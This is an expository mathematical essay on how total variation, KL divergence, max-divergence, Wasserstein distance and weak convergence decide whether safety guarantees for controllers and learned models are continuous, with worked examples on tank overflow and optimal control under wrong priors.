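# How the choice of distance between distributions decides whether a safety guarantee is continuous

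## What makes a safety guarantee continuous, and how are distributions compared?

A mathematical safety guarantee is a proof that a measure of harm stays below a limit. The measure might be the probability that a plant controller lets a tank overflow within a year, or the expected damage from an AI agent's next action. Because the harm depends on chance, the proof starts from a probability distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible event. Engineers almost never know this distribution, so they estimate it from data or train a neural network to imitate it, and the result is slightly wrong.

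How much a slight error matters is a question of continuity, and answering it requires choosing a way to measure the error. Probability theory has several standard distances between distributions, and an error of one hundredth under one can be infinite under another.

A guarantee bounds a number called its harm functional, written $H(P)$ for a distribution $P$ (a functional is a function whose input is a function or, as here, a distribution). $H(P)$ is usually either the probability $P(A)$ of some catastrophic event $A$ or the expected damage $\mathbb{E}_P[h]$, where $h(x)$ is the damage done by outcome $x$. The probability of a catastrophe is the special case of expected damage in which $h$ is 1 on the catastrophe and 0 elsewhere, and the jump in this $h$ causes many problems for continuity.

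A guarantee is continuous in a given distance if $H(P_n)\to H(P)$ for every sequence of distributions $P_n$ whose distance to $P$ tends to zero. A team can then keep the real harm within any chosen tolerance of the proven value $H(P)$ by making its approximation accurate enough. Without continuity, no level of accuracy is enough to ensure this, because approximations arbitrarily close to $P$ can still have harm that differs from $H(P)$ by at least some fixed amount.

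Continuity comes with no rate, though. For a rate one wants the Lipschitz constant, the smallest number $L$ such that

$$|H(P)-H(Q)|\le L\cdot d(P,Q)$$

for all pairs of distributions, where $d$ is the chosen distance. It is the factor by which an error can grow on its way from the distribution to the harm. If $L=1$, an error of one in a million moves the harm by at most one in a million. If $L=10^9$, the same error could move it by a thousand. That guarantee is still perfectly continuous, and nobody should rely on it.

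### Measuring an error and restraining a policy

Safety arguments use distances between distributions for two quite different purposes.

One purpose of a distance between distributions is to measure the size of an error. With an implementation error, the proof covers an ideal distribution, but the deployed system follows a nearby one. With a model error, the guarantee holds for a learned model, but the world follows a nearby distribution. Nobody chooses the discrepancy, and often nobody can calculate it, because one of the two distributions is unknown. Kara and Yüksel (2018), in *Robustness to Incorrect System Models in Stochastic Control*, review how control theorists have handled such errors. The theorists have not agreed on one distance. Many design controllers that cope with every model within a fixed KL divergence of the nominal one, while others use total variation or the Wasserstein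 distance instead (all defined below).

The same paper usefully separates two questions. The first is whether the best achievable cost, computed on the wrong model, approaches the true best cost. The second is whether a policy optimised for the wrong model performs nearly as well as possible on the real system. (A policy is a rule that gives a distribution over actions for each situation.) Safety depends mostly on the second question, because people deploy the policy.

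The other purpose is to restrain an agent. A designer has a trusted policy, whose behaviour is known to be safe, or more often a base policy, which is a learned model of that behaviour. The designer lets the agent pursue its goal only within a certain distance of that policy. The designer chooses how to measure the distance and how large it may be, and a computer can usually estimate it because both policies are available. This distance should not shrink to zero, because the agent would then be identical to the base policy and would have gained nothing from optimising. Distances between policies are common in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains language models on people's ratings of their answers. *Retroactive Advantage Correction* (2026), for example, includes a proof that converts the KL divergence between two policies into a bound on their total variation.

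A single system can involve both purposes. For example, a designer might limit how far a policy can move from a base policy that was learned by imitating safe behaviour. The base policy's distance from safe behaviour is an error that the designer didn't choose, and a bound that works for the limit may be useless for that error.

### The distances

Total variation (TV) is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event:

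$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\sup_A |P(A)-Q(A)|.$$

TV runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions that share no outcomes. It is also the probability that an outcome drawn from $P$ differs from one drawn from $Q$ when the draws are paired to coincide as often as possible.

Papers define TV on different scales, so anyone who copies a constant from one paper into another has to check which scale it is for. *On Choosing and Bounding Probability Metrics* (Gibbs and Su, 2002), a review of ten distances between distributions and the inequalities between them, uses the range from 0 to 1 and notes that some authors define TV as twice this value. Kara and Yüksel use the doubled scale, as do van Erven and Harremoës (2012) in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*. *On f-Divergences* (2018) also states its inequalities on the doubled scale.

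The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, under $P$, of the logarithm of $P$'s probability divided by $Q$'s:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\Vert Q)=\sum_x P(x)\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)},$$

with an integral over densities in place of the sum for continuous outcomes. It is not symmetric, and calling it a distance is a courtesy. The zeros matter most. An outcome with $P(x)=0$ contributes nothing, but an outcome that $P$ allows and $Q$ rules out makes the whole divergence infinite. So $\mathrm{KL}(P\Vert Q)$ can be finite only if $P$ is absolutely continuous with respect to $Q$, meaning that every event of probability zero under $Q$ also has probability zero under $P$. Put in terms of the support, the set of outcomes that a distribution treats as possible, $P$ may not put any probability outside the support of $Q$.

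Swapping the arguments gives $\mathrm{KL}(Q\Vert P)$, which averages under $Q$ and is infinite when $P$ rules out something that $Q$ allows. Ordinary training determines which direction applies. Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017) note in *Wasserstein GAN* that fitting a model by maximum likelihood amounts, with enough data, to minimising $\mathrm{KL}(\text{data}\Vert\text{model})$. The loss is then infinite if the model rules out something real, but barely increases if the model puts a little probability on something impossible.

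The max-divergence replaces the average of the log-ratio by its largest value:

$$D_\infty(P\Vert Q)=\ln\sup_A\frac{P(A)}{Q(A)}.$$

It is the logarithm of the smallest $C$ for which $P(A)\le C\cdot Q(A)$ holds for every event $A$, and such a promise is a likelihood-ratio bound. van Erven and Harremoës treat KL and max-divergence as two members of one family, the Rényi divergences, at order 1 and order infinity. They also work out a case where all members coincide. Take a distribution $Q$ and condition it on an event of probability $q$: every divergence of the result from $Q$ equals $\ln(1/q)$. With $q=0.01$ that is about 4.6, so no event becomes more than 100 times as likely, although the total variation is 0.99. (A quantilizer, an agent that picks at random from the top-rated fraction of a base policy's actions, does exactly this to its base policy.)

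None of the distances so far depends on how far apart two outcomes are. The Wasserstein distance does. It needs a ground metric $d(x,y)$, a distance between single outcomes, and it is the least average distance over which one must move probability mass to turn one distribution into the other:

$$W_1(P,Q)=\inf_{\gamma}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\gamma}[d(x,y)],$$

where $\gamma$ ranges over all joint distributions whose first component follows $P$ and whose second follows $Q$. $W_1$ has units. Measure the outcomes in millimetres instead of metres and it grows a thousandfold, while TV and KL stay put. Whoever picks the ground metric has already decided, to a large extent, which mistakes will count as small.

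Weak convergence comes without a number. A sequence $P_n$ converges weakly to $P$ if

$$\mathbb{E}_{P_n}[f]\to\mathbb{E}_P[f]$$

for every bounded continuous function $f$; in plain words, every smooth and bounded measurement settles down to the right average. When statisticians call an estimate robust to small changes in the data's distribution they mean, as Gibbs and Su point out, continuity in exactly this sense. It is an undemanding notion. Kara and Yüksel (2018), in *Robustness to Incorrect Priors in Partially Observed Stochastic Control*, note that the distribution of a growing random sample converges weakly to its source but in general does not converge to it in total variation.

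There is a neat way to see why the choice among these distances decides which guarantees are continuous. Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues (2009), in *On Integral Probability Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary Classification*, study distances of the form

$$\sup_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\big|\mathbb{E}_P[f]-\mathbb{E}_Q[f]\big|,$$

the worst-case change in an expectation over some class $\mathcal{F}$ of test functions. Let $\mathcal{F}$ contain all functions with values between 0 and 1, and the result is TV. Let it contain all functions whose value changes by at most $d(x,y)$ between $x$ and $y$, and the result is $W_1$. Since expected damage is itself the expectation of a function, the Lipschitz constants come for free:

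- If the damage $h$ lies between 0 and $M$, the expected damage has Lipschitz constant at most $M$ in TV, however jagged $h$ is.
- If $h$ changes by at most $K$ per unit of ground distance, the expected damage has Lipschitz constant at most $K$ in $W_1$, even if $h$ has no upper limit.

TV requires damage to be bounded, and $W_1$ requires it to vary without sudden jumps. Many realistic harms meet only one of these conditions. TV and $W_1$ belong to one family of distances, and KL belongs to another, built from the ratio of the two distributions' probabilities. Sriperumbudur and colleagues prove that TV is the only non-trivial distance in both families, which helps explain why so many arguments use it.

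### Three errors, measured five ways

In the table, $P$ is the exact distribution and $Q$ the approximation, and each row is an error that somebody might reasonably call small.

| Error | TV | $\mathrm{KL}(P\Vert Q)$ | $\mathrm{KL}(Q\Vert P)$ | Largest ratio $Q(A)/P(A)$ | $W_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement: the outcome 0 predicted as 0.01 | 1 | infinite | infinite | infinite | 0.01 |
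| Misplaced rare mass: probability 0.001 moved from 0 to 1,000,000 | 0.001 | about 0.001 | infinite | infinite | 1,000 |
| Reweighting: a harm of probability $10^{-6}$ raised to $10^{-3}$, outcomes one unit apart | about 0.001 | about 0.001 | about 0.006 | about 1,000 | about 0.001 |

The situation in the displacement row is common, though it looks pathological. The event "exactly 0" has probability 1 under $P$ and 0 under $Q$, so TV takes its largest possible value. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024), a textbook, points out that any two distinct single points give the same result and calls TV too crude for such comparisons. Arjovsky and colleagues give a more spread-out example, in which $P$ is uniform on a vertical line segment in the plane and $Q$ is uniform on the same segment shifted sideways by $\theta$. Then $W_1=|\theta|$, while TV is 1 and KL is infinite in both directions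 for every $\theta$ other than zero. The same problem arises in control whenever the system is deterministic. Kara and Yüksel observe that as the error in the model's predicted next state shrinks, the predictions converge weakly, but TV stays at its maximum until the error is exactly zero.

In the row for misplaced rare mass, $P$ gives the outcome 0 probability 1 and $Q$ gives it probability 0.999, so $\mathrm{KL}(P\Vert Q)=\ln(1/0.999)$, about 0.001. $\mathrm{KL}(Q\Vert P)$ is infinite because $Q$ gives positive probability to an outcome that has probability zero under $P$. The Wasserstein distance is $W_1=0.001\times 1{,}000{,}000=1{,}000$. If the outcomes are losses in dollars, TV is small because the loss almost never happens, and $W_1$ is large because the average loss is a thousand dollars higher under $Q$.

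Reweighting changes the probabilities of outcomes but not which outcomes are possible. In this example, harm becomes a thousand times as likely, which is disastrous for most safety cases, yet TV, $W_1$ and both KL divergences stay below one hundredth. In $\mathrm{KL}(Q\Vert P)$, the harm contributes $10^{-3}\ln 1000\approx 0.0069$, and the harmless outcome, now slightly less likely, subtracts about 0.0010. The total is small because the thousandfold increase enters only through its logarithm, which is multiplied by a small probability. Of the five measures, only the ratio is large, at 1,000. This is consistent with the Lipschitz bound for TV, since the absolute probability of harm changed by only 0.001, but an error of that size is far too large for a guarantee of "at most two in a million".

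### Which distance bounds which

The distances fall into an order. Max-divergence bounds KL, for the simple reason that the largest value of the log-ratio is at least its average; van Erven and Harremoës prove more generally that Rényi divergence never decreases with its order. KL bounds TV through Pinsker's inequality, and TV bounds $W_1$ once one multiplies it by the diameter of the outcome space, the largest ground distance between any two outcomes:

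$$\mathrm{KL}(P\Vert Q)\le D_\infty(P\Vert Q),\qquad \mathrm{TV}(P,Q)\le\sqrt{\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(P\Vert Q)},\qquad W_1(P,Q)\le \mathrm{diam}\cdot\mathrm{TV}(P,Q).$$

The last inequality holds because a fraction TV of the mass has to move, and none of it can move further than the diameter. Gibbs and Su prove it by pairing draws from the two distributions.

If closeness in KL forces closeness in TV, then a guarantee that is continuous in TV is also continuous in KL, so the order reverses for guarantees. On a bounded outcome space, a guarantee that is continuous in $W_1$ is also continuous in every stronger distance, including TV and KL. Arjovsky and colleagues state the corresponding ordering for compact spaces, where convergence in $W_1$ is equivalent to weak convergence. A guarantee can be continuous in $W_1$ but discontinuous in TV only if the outcome space has infinite diameter. If the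 diameter is finite but very large, continuity in $W_1$ still implies continuity in TV, but the constant relating the two distances may be too large to be useful.

Pinsker's inequality makes the probability of a catastrophe continuous in KL, but its square root is infinitely steep at zero, so there is no finite Lipschitz constant. Using the inequality to guarantee that a probability changes by less than one in a million requires a KL divergence below $2\times10^{-12}$. *On f-Divergences* notes that for small TV the least possible KL is quadratic in TV, so a better proof would not remove the problem.

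Large divergences have the opposite problem. Once KL reaches 2, Pinsker's bound on TV is 1 or more, which was true anyway. *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) lists two replacements from the statistics literature, the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality and Tsybakov's version of it,

$$\mathrm{TV}\le 1-\tfrac12 e^{-\mathrm{KL}},$$

which always stays below 1. *Retroactive Advantage Correction* takes whichever of Pinsker's and Tsybakov's bounds is smaller, with the crossover at a KL of about 1.63. In its simulations the combined bound always held, but at small KL it was about ten times too large. For a limit on a policy these are the relevant numbers, since such a limit can easily allow a divergence of several units. At a KL of 5 the bound on TV is 0.997, which permits nearly any change in behaviour.

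In general, no bound holds in the reverse direction, and shrinking the numbers in the table gives counterexamples. In the displacement row, replacing 0.01 with ever smaller values sends $W_1$ to zero but leaves TV at 1. In the row for misplaced rare mass, replacing 0.001 with one in a billion lowers TV to one in a billion, but $\mathrm{KL}(Q\Vert P)$ is still infinite. In the reweighting row, the true probability of harm is $\varepsilon^2$ and the approximate one is $\varepsilon$, with $\varepsilon=10^{-3}$. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, $\mathrm{KL}(Q\Vert P)$ behaves like $\varepsilon\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ and vanishes, while the ratio of the approximate probability to the true one, $1/\varepsilon$, grows without limit.

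The diameter cannot be dropped from the bound on $W_1$ either. Gibbs and Su repeat a standard example in which a share $1/n$ of the mass sits at the point $n$ and the rest sits at 0. As $n$ grows, the distributions converge weakly to a point mass at 0, and their TV distance from it tends to zero. Their Wasserstein distance from it stays at 1, because a mass of $1/n$ has to move a distance of $n$.

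### Finite outcome sets

All of this leans on infinity somewhere, whether in points that come arbitrarily close together or in outcomes that lie arbitrarily far away. A computer has neither. Its numbers have finitely many digits, and a language model with a maximum output length can produce only finitely many texts. On a finite set with a smallest distance $d_{\min}$ between distinct outcomes, Gibbs and Su supply the missing reverse bound:

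$$d_{\min}\cdot\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)\le W_1(P,Q)\le\mathrm{diam}\cdot\mathrm{TV}(P,Q).$$

On a finite set, the same sequences converge in TV, in $W_1$ and weakly, so a guarantee continuous in one of these senses is continuous in all. Continuity can still fail for KL and the likelihood ratio, because some outcomes may have probability zero. Suppose a harm has probability 0 under $P$ and $1/n$ under the approximations $Q_n$, and TV tends to zero. Then $\mathrm{KL}(Q_n\Vert P)$ and the corresponding max-divergence are infinite for every $n$. The reverse divergence $\mathrm{KL}(P\Vert Q_n)$ tends to zero, because van Erven and Harremoës show that every Rényi divergence on a finite set is continuous in its second argument. The failure on a finite set therefore comes only from outcomes that have probability zero under $P$ but positive probability under its approximations.

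Even when $W_1$ and TV agree on which sequences converge, a bound on $W_1$ can constrain TV very little. If the outcomes are numbers on a grid with spacing 0.01, the displacement error from the table gives $\mathrm{TV}\le 0.01/0.01=1$, which is true of any two distributions. In standard double-precision arithmetic, the gap between 1 and the next larger number is about $2\times10^{-16}$, so the factor that converts a bound on $W_1$ into a bound on TV is at least several quadrillion. For texts of 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that a language model handles), with the number of differing tokens as the ground metric, the smallest distance is 1 and the diameter is 1,000. The conversion factor is then only 1, but an average displacement of one token per text already makes the bound on TV vacuous.

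On a computer, then, the practical question is often how large the constant is, and this holds even for a guarantee that is continuous in a strong distance. Kara and Yüksel give an explicit constant for a controller that minimises a discounted sum of future costs with a wrong model of how the system moves. Let no single cost exceed $c$, let each further step into the future shrink a cost by a factor $\beta$, and let $\delta$ be the worst one-step error of the model in TV, on the scale from 0 to 2. The best achievable cost then shifts by at most

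$$c\,\frac{\beta}{(1-\beta)^2}\,\delta,$$

and the loss from running the wrongly optimised policy on the real system is at most twice that. With $\beta=0.9$ the factor in front of $c\,\delta$ is 90. With $\beta=0.99$ it is 9,900, so a model error of 0.001 could shift the best achievable cost by $9.9c$, about a tenth of the largest total cost that the controller could ever run up.

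## Which guarantees survive a small total variation error but fail under a small Wasserstein error?

The simplest guarantee of this kind bounds the probability of a catastrophe. Let $A$ be the set of catastrophic outcomes, and let the harm functional be $H(P)=P(A)$. A TV error of $\varepsilon$ changes $P(A)$ by at most $\varepsilon$, by the definition of TV.

A small Wasserstein error can raise the probability of harm from 0 to 1. Let the set of harmful outcomes $A$ contain every number above 0, let $P$ put all its probability on 0, and let $P_n$ put all its probability on $1/n$. The Wasserstein distance between $P$ and $P_n$ is $1/n$, which shrinks to 0 as $n$ grows, but $P(A)=0$ and $P_n(A)=1$ for every $n$. For example, if the outcome is the water level in a tank, measured from the brim, the water exactly reaches the brim under $P$ but always spills over slightly under $P_n$.

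Optimisation tends to put distributions exactly on the edge of the catastrophe, where $P$ sits, so the example is less contrived than it looks. If a fuller tank earns more money and the controller's model contains no noise, the best plan is to fill the tank to the brim.

### Open and closed catastrophes

An open set, such as $x>0$, contains none of its boundary, and a closed set, such as $x\ge 0$, contains all of it. The difference matters for weak convergence. By the portmanteau theorem, a standard list of conditions equivalent to weak convergence, a sequence $P_n$ that converges weakly to $P$ satisfies

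$$\limsup_n P_n(A)\le P(A)\ \text{ for closed } A,\qquad \liminf_n P_n(A)\ge P(A)\ \text{ for open } A.$$

If the boundary of $A$ has probability zero under $P$, then $P_n(A)$ converges to $P(A)$. The inequalities arise because probability mass can approach a boundary and reach it only in the limit. In that limit, a closed set gains the mass that reaches its boundary from outside, and an open set loses the mass that reaches its boundary from inside. Convergence in $W_1$ implies weak convergence, so these results also hold as the Wasserstein error goes to zero.

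A safety guarantee needs continuity in only one direction, because it still holds if the real harm is lower than the proven value. The direction depends on whether the error is in the implementation (the proof covers $P$ but the deployed system follows $P_n$) or in the model (the proof covers $P_n$ but the world follows $P$).

| | Open $A$: all $x>0$ | Closed $A$: all $x\ge0$ |
|---|---|---|
| Implementation error | Fails. $P$ at 0, $P_n$ at $1/n$: proven harm 0, real harm 1 | Safe in the limit: $\limsup P_n(A)\le P(A)$ |
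| Model error | Safe in the limit: $P(A)\le\liminf P_n(A)$ | Fails. $P$ at 0, $P_n$ at $-1/n$: proven harm 0, real harm 1 |

In practice this gives little protection. No gauge can distinguish "at the brim" from "above the brim", so a guarantee that holds for one and fails for the other depends on a convention about inequality signs. The safe cells also don't bound how quickly the models become accurate. Suppose the true water level is a billionth of a metre above the brim, and the $n$-th model predicts a level lower by $1/n$ metres. The catastrophe $x>0$ is open, so the models must eventually predict it, but every model up to the billionth gives it probability zero. A team that knows only its model can't tell whether it is past that point.

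### The price of a margin

Engineers usually deal with untrustworthy boundaries by leaving a margin, and that works here. Write $A^r$ for the set of outcomes that lie within distance $r$ of $A$. Then for every $r>0$,

$$P_n(A)\le P(A^r)+\frac{W_1(P_n,P)}{r}.$$

To prove the bound, we pair outcomes $y$ of $P_n$ with outcomes $x$ of $P$ so that their average distance is $W_1$ (or as close to it as we like). Whenever $y$ is in $A$, either $x$ is within $r$ of $A$ or the pair is more than $r$ apart. The probability that $x$ is within $r$ of $A$ is $P(A^r)$. By Markov's inequality, the probability that the pair is more than $r$ apart is at most $W_1/r$. Adding the two probabilities gives the bound.

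The argument still holds if $P$ and $P_n$ are swapped, so the margin covers both model error and implementation error, and it no longer matters whether $A$ contains its boundary. The team has to prove its guarantee for the enlarged catastrophe set $A^r$, under whichever distribution it knows.

Suppose a tank overflows if its highest level in a year reaches 5 metres. A learned model gives this peak a normal distribution with mean 4 metres and standard deviation 0.2 metres. Overflow is five standard deviations above the mean, so its probability under the model is $2.9\times10^{-7}$. Suppose also that the model's distribution is within 1 millimetre of the true one in $W_1$, which is very accurate for a tank.

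| Margin $r$ | Model's probability of a peak above $5-r$ metres | $W_1/r$ | Bound on real overflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 m | 0.0000034 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| 0.34 m | 0.00048 | 0.0029 | 0.0034 |
| 0.50 m | 0.0062 | 0.0020 | 0.0082 |

A margin of 0.34 metres is about the best choice, and it still leaves a bound roughly 12,000 times the model's own overflow probability. Little of this gap comes from looseness in the inequality. Raising the highest 0.26% of the model's peaks to 5 metres moves the distribution by about 1 millimetre on average, so a true overflow probability of 0.0026 is compatible with the assumed accuracy. Because $W_1$ measures average displacement, a small $W_1$ error does little to constrain rare events. To certify an overflow probability of one in a million for this tank, the margin bound needs a $W_1$ error of about 12 nanometres.

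A limit on the largest displacement gives a much tighter bound than a limit on the average. If the team knows that it can pair the model's peaks with real ones so that no pair differs by more than 1 centimetre, the Markov term disappears. The real overflow probability is then at most the model's probability of a peak above 4.99 metres, which is $3.7\times10^{-7}$. This bound is about nine thousand times smaller than the previous one, even though the assumption allows an average error ten times larger.

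The margin bound also gives a rate when $P$ puts no lump of probability on the boundary. Let the outcome be a single number, let $A$ be everything above a threshold, and let the density of $P$ never exceed $M$. The strip of width $r$ then has probability at most $Mr$, and setting $r=\sqrt{W_1/M}$ gives

$$|P_n(A)-P(A)|\le 2\sqrt{M\,W_1(P_n,P)}.$$

The square root is unavoidable because, if the density equals $M$ just below the threshold, moving a thin strip of outcomes across the threshold changes the probability by $\sqrt{2M\,W_1}$. As with Pinsker's inequality, the guarantee is continuous but has infinite slope at zero error.

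### Optimal decisions under a wrong prior

In all of these examples, the catastrophe stays fixed while the distribution changes. In control problems, the harm also depends on a policy, which the designer may have optimised for the wrong distribution. Kara and Yüksel study this in their paper on incorrect priors. In their model, a state $x$ follows a prior distribution $P$. A controller receives a reading $y$ from a sensor (an observation channel, in the paper's terms), chooses an action $u$ and incurs a cost $c(x,u)$. The harm functional $J^*(P)$ is the lowest expected cost that any policy can achieve.

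The optimal cost is continuous in the prior under TV. If costs lie between 0 and $c$, it changes by at most $2c\cdot\mathrm{TV}(P_n,P)$, with TV measured on a scale from 0 to 1. A policy optimised for the wrong prior loses at most $4c\cdot\mathrm{TV}(P_n,P)$ compared with the best policy. Both constants can be halved because the costs are never negative. The proof works because both priors pass through the same sensor. Kara and Yüksel show that the joint distributions of state and reading then differ in TV by exactly as much as the priors do, so no policy can enlarge the error through its use of the readings.

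If the controller acts repeatedly and costs are discounted by a factor $\beta$ at each step, the bounds for a wrong prior grow only by a factor of $1/(1-\beta)$. For $\beta=0.99$ that factor is 100, compared with 9,900 for an error in the model of how the system moves. The difference arises because a wrong prior introduces an error only at the start, while a wrong model of the dynamics introduces a new one at every step.

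Kara and Yüksel prove with a small example that the optimal cost can jump under weak convergence. States, readings and actions all lie between 0 and 1, and the cost is the squared error $(x-u)^2$, so the best action is the average of the state given the reading. Half the time the sensor reports the state exactly. Otherwise it reports 0, as a receiver might when a message is lost. The true prior $P$ gives the states 0 and 1 probability one half each. The approximation $P_n$ replaces the state 0 with $1/n$, so the $W_1$ error is $1/(2n)$.

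Under $P$, a reading of 1 settles the matter. A reading of 0 occurs with probability 3/4, either because the state is 0 (probability 1/2) or because the state is 1 and the message got lost (probability 1/4). The state is therefore 1 with probability 1/3, the best action is 1/3, and the average squared error is $\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac23=\tfrac29$. The optimal cost is

$$J^*(P)=\tfrac34\cdot\tfrac29=\tfrac16.$$

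Under $P_n$, the state is never 0, so a reading of 0 always means a lost message. This happens half the time, and both states are then equally likely. The best action is the midpoint between $1/n$ and 1. Every other reading reveals the state and costs nothing. So

$$J^*(P_n)=\tfrac12\left(\frac{n-1}{2n}\right)^2=\frac{(n-1)^2}{8n^2}\longrightarrow\tfrac18.$$

The displacement from 0 to $1/n$ is tiny, but it lets the controller distinguish a low state from a lost message. The adapted Wasserstein distance, a stricter version of $W_1$, compares both where the outcomes lie and what an agent could know at each step.

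Both the preprint and the journal version give the limit of $J^*(P_n)$ as 3/16, but direct calculation gives 1/8. Another theorem in the same paper also rules out 3/16, because its conditions hold here and under them the limit cannot exceed 1/6. The printed formula, $(3n^2+2n+3)/16n^2$, is the cost of running the policy optimised for $P_n$ when the true distribution is $P$. The claim of discontinuity still holds, since 1/8 also differs from $J^*(P) = 1/6$.

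The number this slip produces matters for safety. A designer who learns $P_n$ computes a cost of about 0.125. In the world, the best possible cost is 0.167, and the designer's policy has a cost of 0.188, which is 50% higher than the computed figure. The gap between the computed and true cost remains however small the displacement becomes.

Implementation error can do worse. Suppose the designer knows $P$ exactly and optimises for it, but the deployed system follows $P_n$. Under $P$, any reading other than 0 means that the state is 1, so a rule that sets $u=1$ for every non-zero reading and $u=1/3$ for 0 is optimal. Under $P_n$, the same rule sets $u=1$ when the reading and the state are both $1/n$. Its cost tends to 7/18, or about 0.389, more than twice the proven value of 1/6. This happens because optimality does not constrain the policy at readings that have probability zero under $P$.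 A rule that varies continuously with the reading would set $u$ to about 1/3 at $1/n$ too, and its cost would tend to 1/6.

Kara and Yüksel give two more examples with squared-error costs. In one, a sensor reports only whether the state is below 1/2. The true states, 1/2 and 1, give the same reading, but the approximate states, $1/2-1/n$ and 1, give different readings.

In the other example, the true state is uniform between 0 and 1. The approximate prior divides the interval into $2n$ equal stripes and puts twice the true density on every other stripe and none on the rest. The sensor reports the state half the time and uniform random noise otherwise.

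| Sensor | Optimal cost computed on the approximate prior, in the limit | Best possible real cost | Real cost of the policy optimised for the approximate prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact half the time, otherwise 0 | 1/8 ≈ 0.125 | 1/6 ≈ 0.167 | 3/16 ≈ 0.188 |
| Reports only "below 1/2" or not | 0 | 1/16 ≈ 0.063 | 1/8 = 0.125 |
| Exact half the time, otherwise noise (striped prior) | 1/18 ≈ 0.056 | 1/16 ≈ 0.063 | 2/27 ≈ 0.074 |

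In every row the computed cost is too low. For the sensors that are exact half the time, an error in this direction is expected. Kara and Yüksel prove that if the distribution of readings varies weakly continuously with the state, the action set is convex, and costs are non-negative, bounded and continuous, then $\limsup J^*(P_n)\le J^*(P)$. In the limit, a learned prior can therefore make the problem look easier than it is but never harder, which is the unsafe direction for an error in a safety case.

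The sensor that reports only which side of 1/2 the state is on violates the condition, because its reading jumps at 1/2. The computed cost can then be too high or too low. For example, if the true states are 0 and 1/2 and the approximate ones are 0 and $1/2-1/n$, the computed cost tends to 1/16, while the true optimum is 0.

The striped prior is the most troubling of these examples. As the stripes narrow, the probability of every fixed event converges to its true value, so a bound on any fixed catastrophe would survive, whatever the shape of its boundary. The TV distance stays at 1/2 because, for every $n$, the set of double-density stripes has probability 1 under the approximation and 1/2 under the truth. That set changes with $n$, and an optimised policy can change with it. The policy treats any reading from an empty stripe as noise, and re-optimising for a larger $n$ moves this rule to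 the new stripes.

### Sensors that restore continuity

The optimal cost becomes continuous again if the sensor is blurry enough. Kara and Yüksel require that, as one state approaches another, the distributions of their sensor readings approach each other in TV. If costs are also bounded and continuous and the action set is compact (closed and bounded, for actions described by a list of numbers), then weak convergence to the true prior is enough to make the computed optimal cost converge to the true optimal cost. The real cost of the policy optimised for the wrong prior also converges to the true optimal cost.

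A sensor qualifies if it reports the state plus noise with a continuous density, such as Gaussian noise. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the readings from two states a small distance $\delta$ apart differ in TV by about $0.4\,\delta/\sigma$, so a shift of $0.01\,\sigma$ changes the distribution of readings by only 0.004. In the lost-message example, by contrast, the readings from the states 0 and $1/n$ differ in TV by 1/2 for every $n$. A designer can also add such noise to repair a sensor that does not qualify.

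For a rate, Kara and Yüksel need a little more. Let $f(x,y)$ be the density of the reading $y$ in state $x$, relative to a probability distribution that doesn't depend on the state. If the product $c(x,u)f(x,y)$ changes by at most $\alpha$ per unit of $x$, for all readings and actions, then

$$|J^*(P_n)-J^*(P)|\le\alpha\,W_1(P_n,P).$$

A precise sensor has a density with steep sides, so $\alpha$ is large. More precise sensors therefore make this guarantee more fragile, even though they lower the cost.

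The result on weak convergence holds only if the costs are bounded. In another example by Kara and Yüksel, the sensor emits pure noise and the cost is squared error on the whole real line. The $n$th prior puts nearly all of its probability close to 0 and the remaining $1/n$ at about $\pm\sqrt n$. These priors converge weakly to a point mass at 0, where the optimal cost is 0, but the optimal cost is 1 for every prior in the sequence.

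With repeated decisions and discounted costs, weak convergence of the priors is still enough if the dynamics are weakly continuous too. Under the same conditions, the long-run average cost can be discontinuous. In an example adapted from one by Kara and Yüksel, the state doubles at every step, the sensor emits pure noise, and the cost is the squared error in guessing the state after clipping it to the range from −1 to 1. A system that starts at 0 stays there and has zero cost. If the system instead starts at $1/n$ or $-1/n$ with equal probability, the clipped state reaches 1 or −1 after about $\log_2 n$ steps and stays there, but the controller never learns which value it has. The smallest expected cost is then 1 at every step, so the long-run average cost is 1 for every $n$. The discounted cost still tends to 0, because the steps with cost 1 start later as $n$ grows.

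A sensor that meets the continuity condition also can't correct for errors in the dynamics. Kara and Yüksel's *Robustness to Approximations and Model Learning in MDPs and POMDPs* (decision processes with fully and partly observed states) describes a system that starts at 1. From 1 or −1 it jumps to 1 or −1 with equal probability, and from anywhere else it falls to 0 and stays there. The approximate model is the same, except that its jumps land $1/n$ short of 1 or −1. The sensor emits pure noise, which meets the continuity condition trivially, and the cost is again squared error. The real system keeps jumping, so its optimal discounted cost is $\beta/(1-\beta)$. In the model, the state jumps once and then falls to 0, so the computed cost tends to $\beta$ as $n$ grows. With $\beta=0.9$, the computed cost approaches 0.9, while the real cost is 9.

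### Learning a distribution from samples

Learning often provides only weak convergence. The simplest estimate of a distribution from $n$ independent samples is the empirical distribution, which gives each sample probability $1/n$. If the source has a density, the empirical distribution converges to it weakly, but the TV distance between them is 1 at every sample size, because the event "the outcome is one of the $n$ sampled values" has probability 1 under the estimate and 0 under the source. Kara and Yüksel note that no sequence of discrete distributions converges in TV to a distribution with a density.

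A bound on the probability of a single fixed catastrophe $A$ doesn't have this problem. If the team chose $A$ before looking at the samples, the share of samples that fall in $A$ converges to $P(A)$ by the law of large numbers, whether $A$ is open, closed or neither. Weak convergence alone doesn't guarantee that the probability of $A$ converges.

A policy optimised on the samples does not have this protection. Suppose the state is uniform between 0 and 1 and, as with the striped prior, the sensor reports the state half the time and uniform noise otherwise. Under the empirical distribution, a reading that equals a sampled value is certainly genuine and any other reading is certainly noise. The optimal policy therefore repeats exact matches and otherwise chooses the sample mean. Its mean squared error under the empirical distribution is close to $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac1{12}=\tfrac1{24}$, since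 a uniform state has variance 1/12.

In the real world, a reading matches a sampled value with probability zero, so the policy always chooses the sample mean, and its cost is close to 1/12. That is twice the computed cost and worse than the 1/16 that the best policy achieves. Collecting more samples never closes the gap. In machine learning, the same failure is called overfitting.

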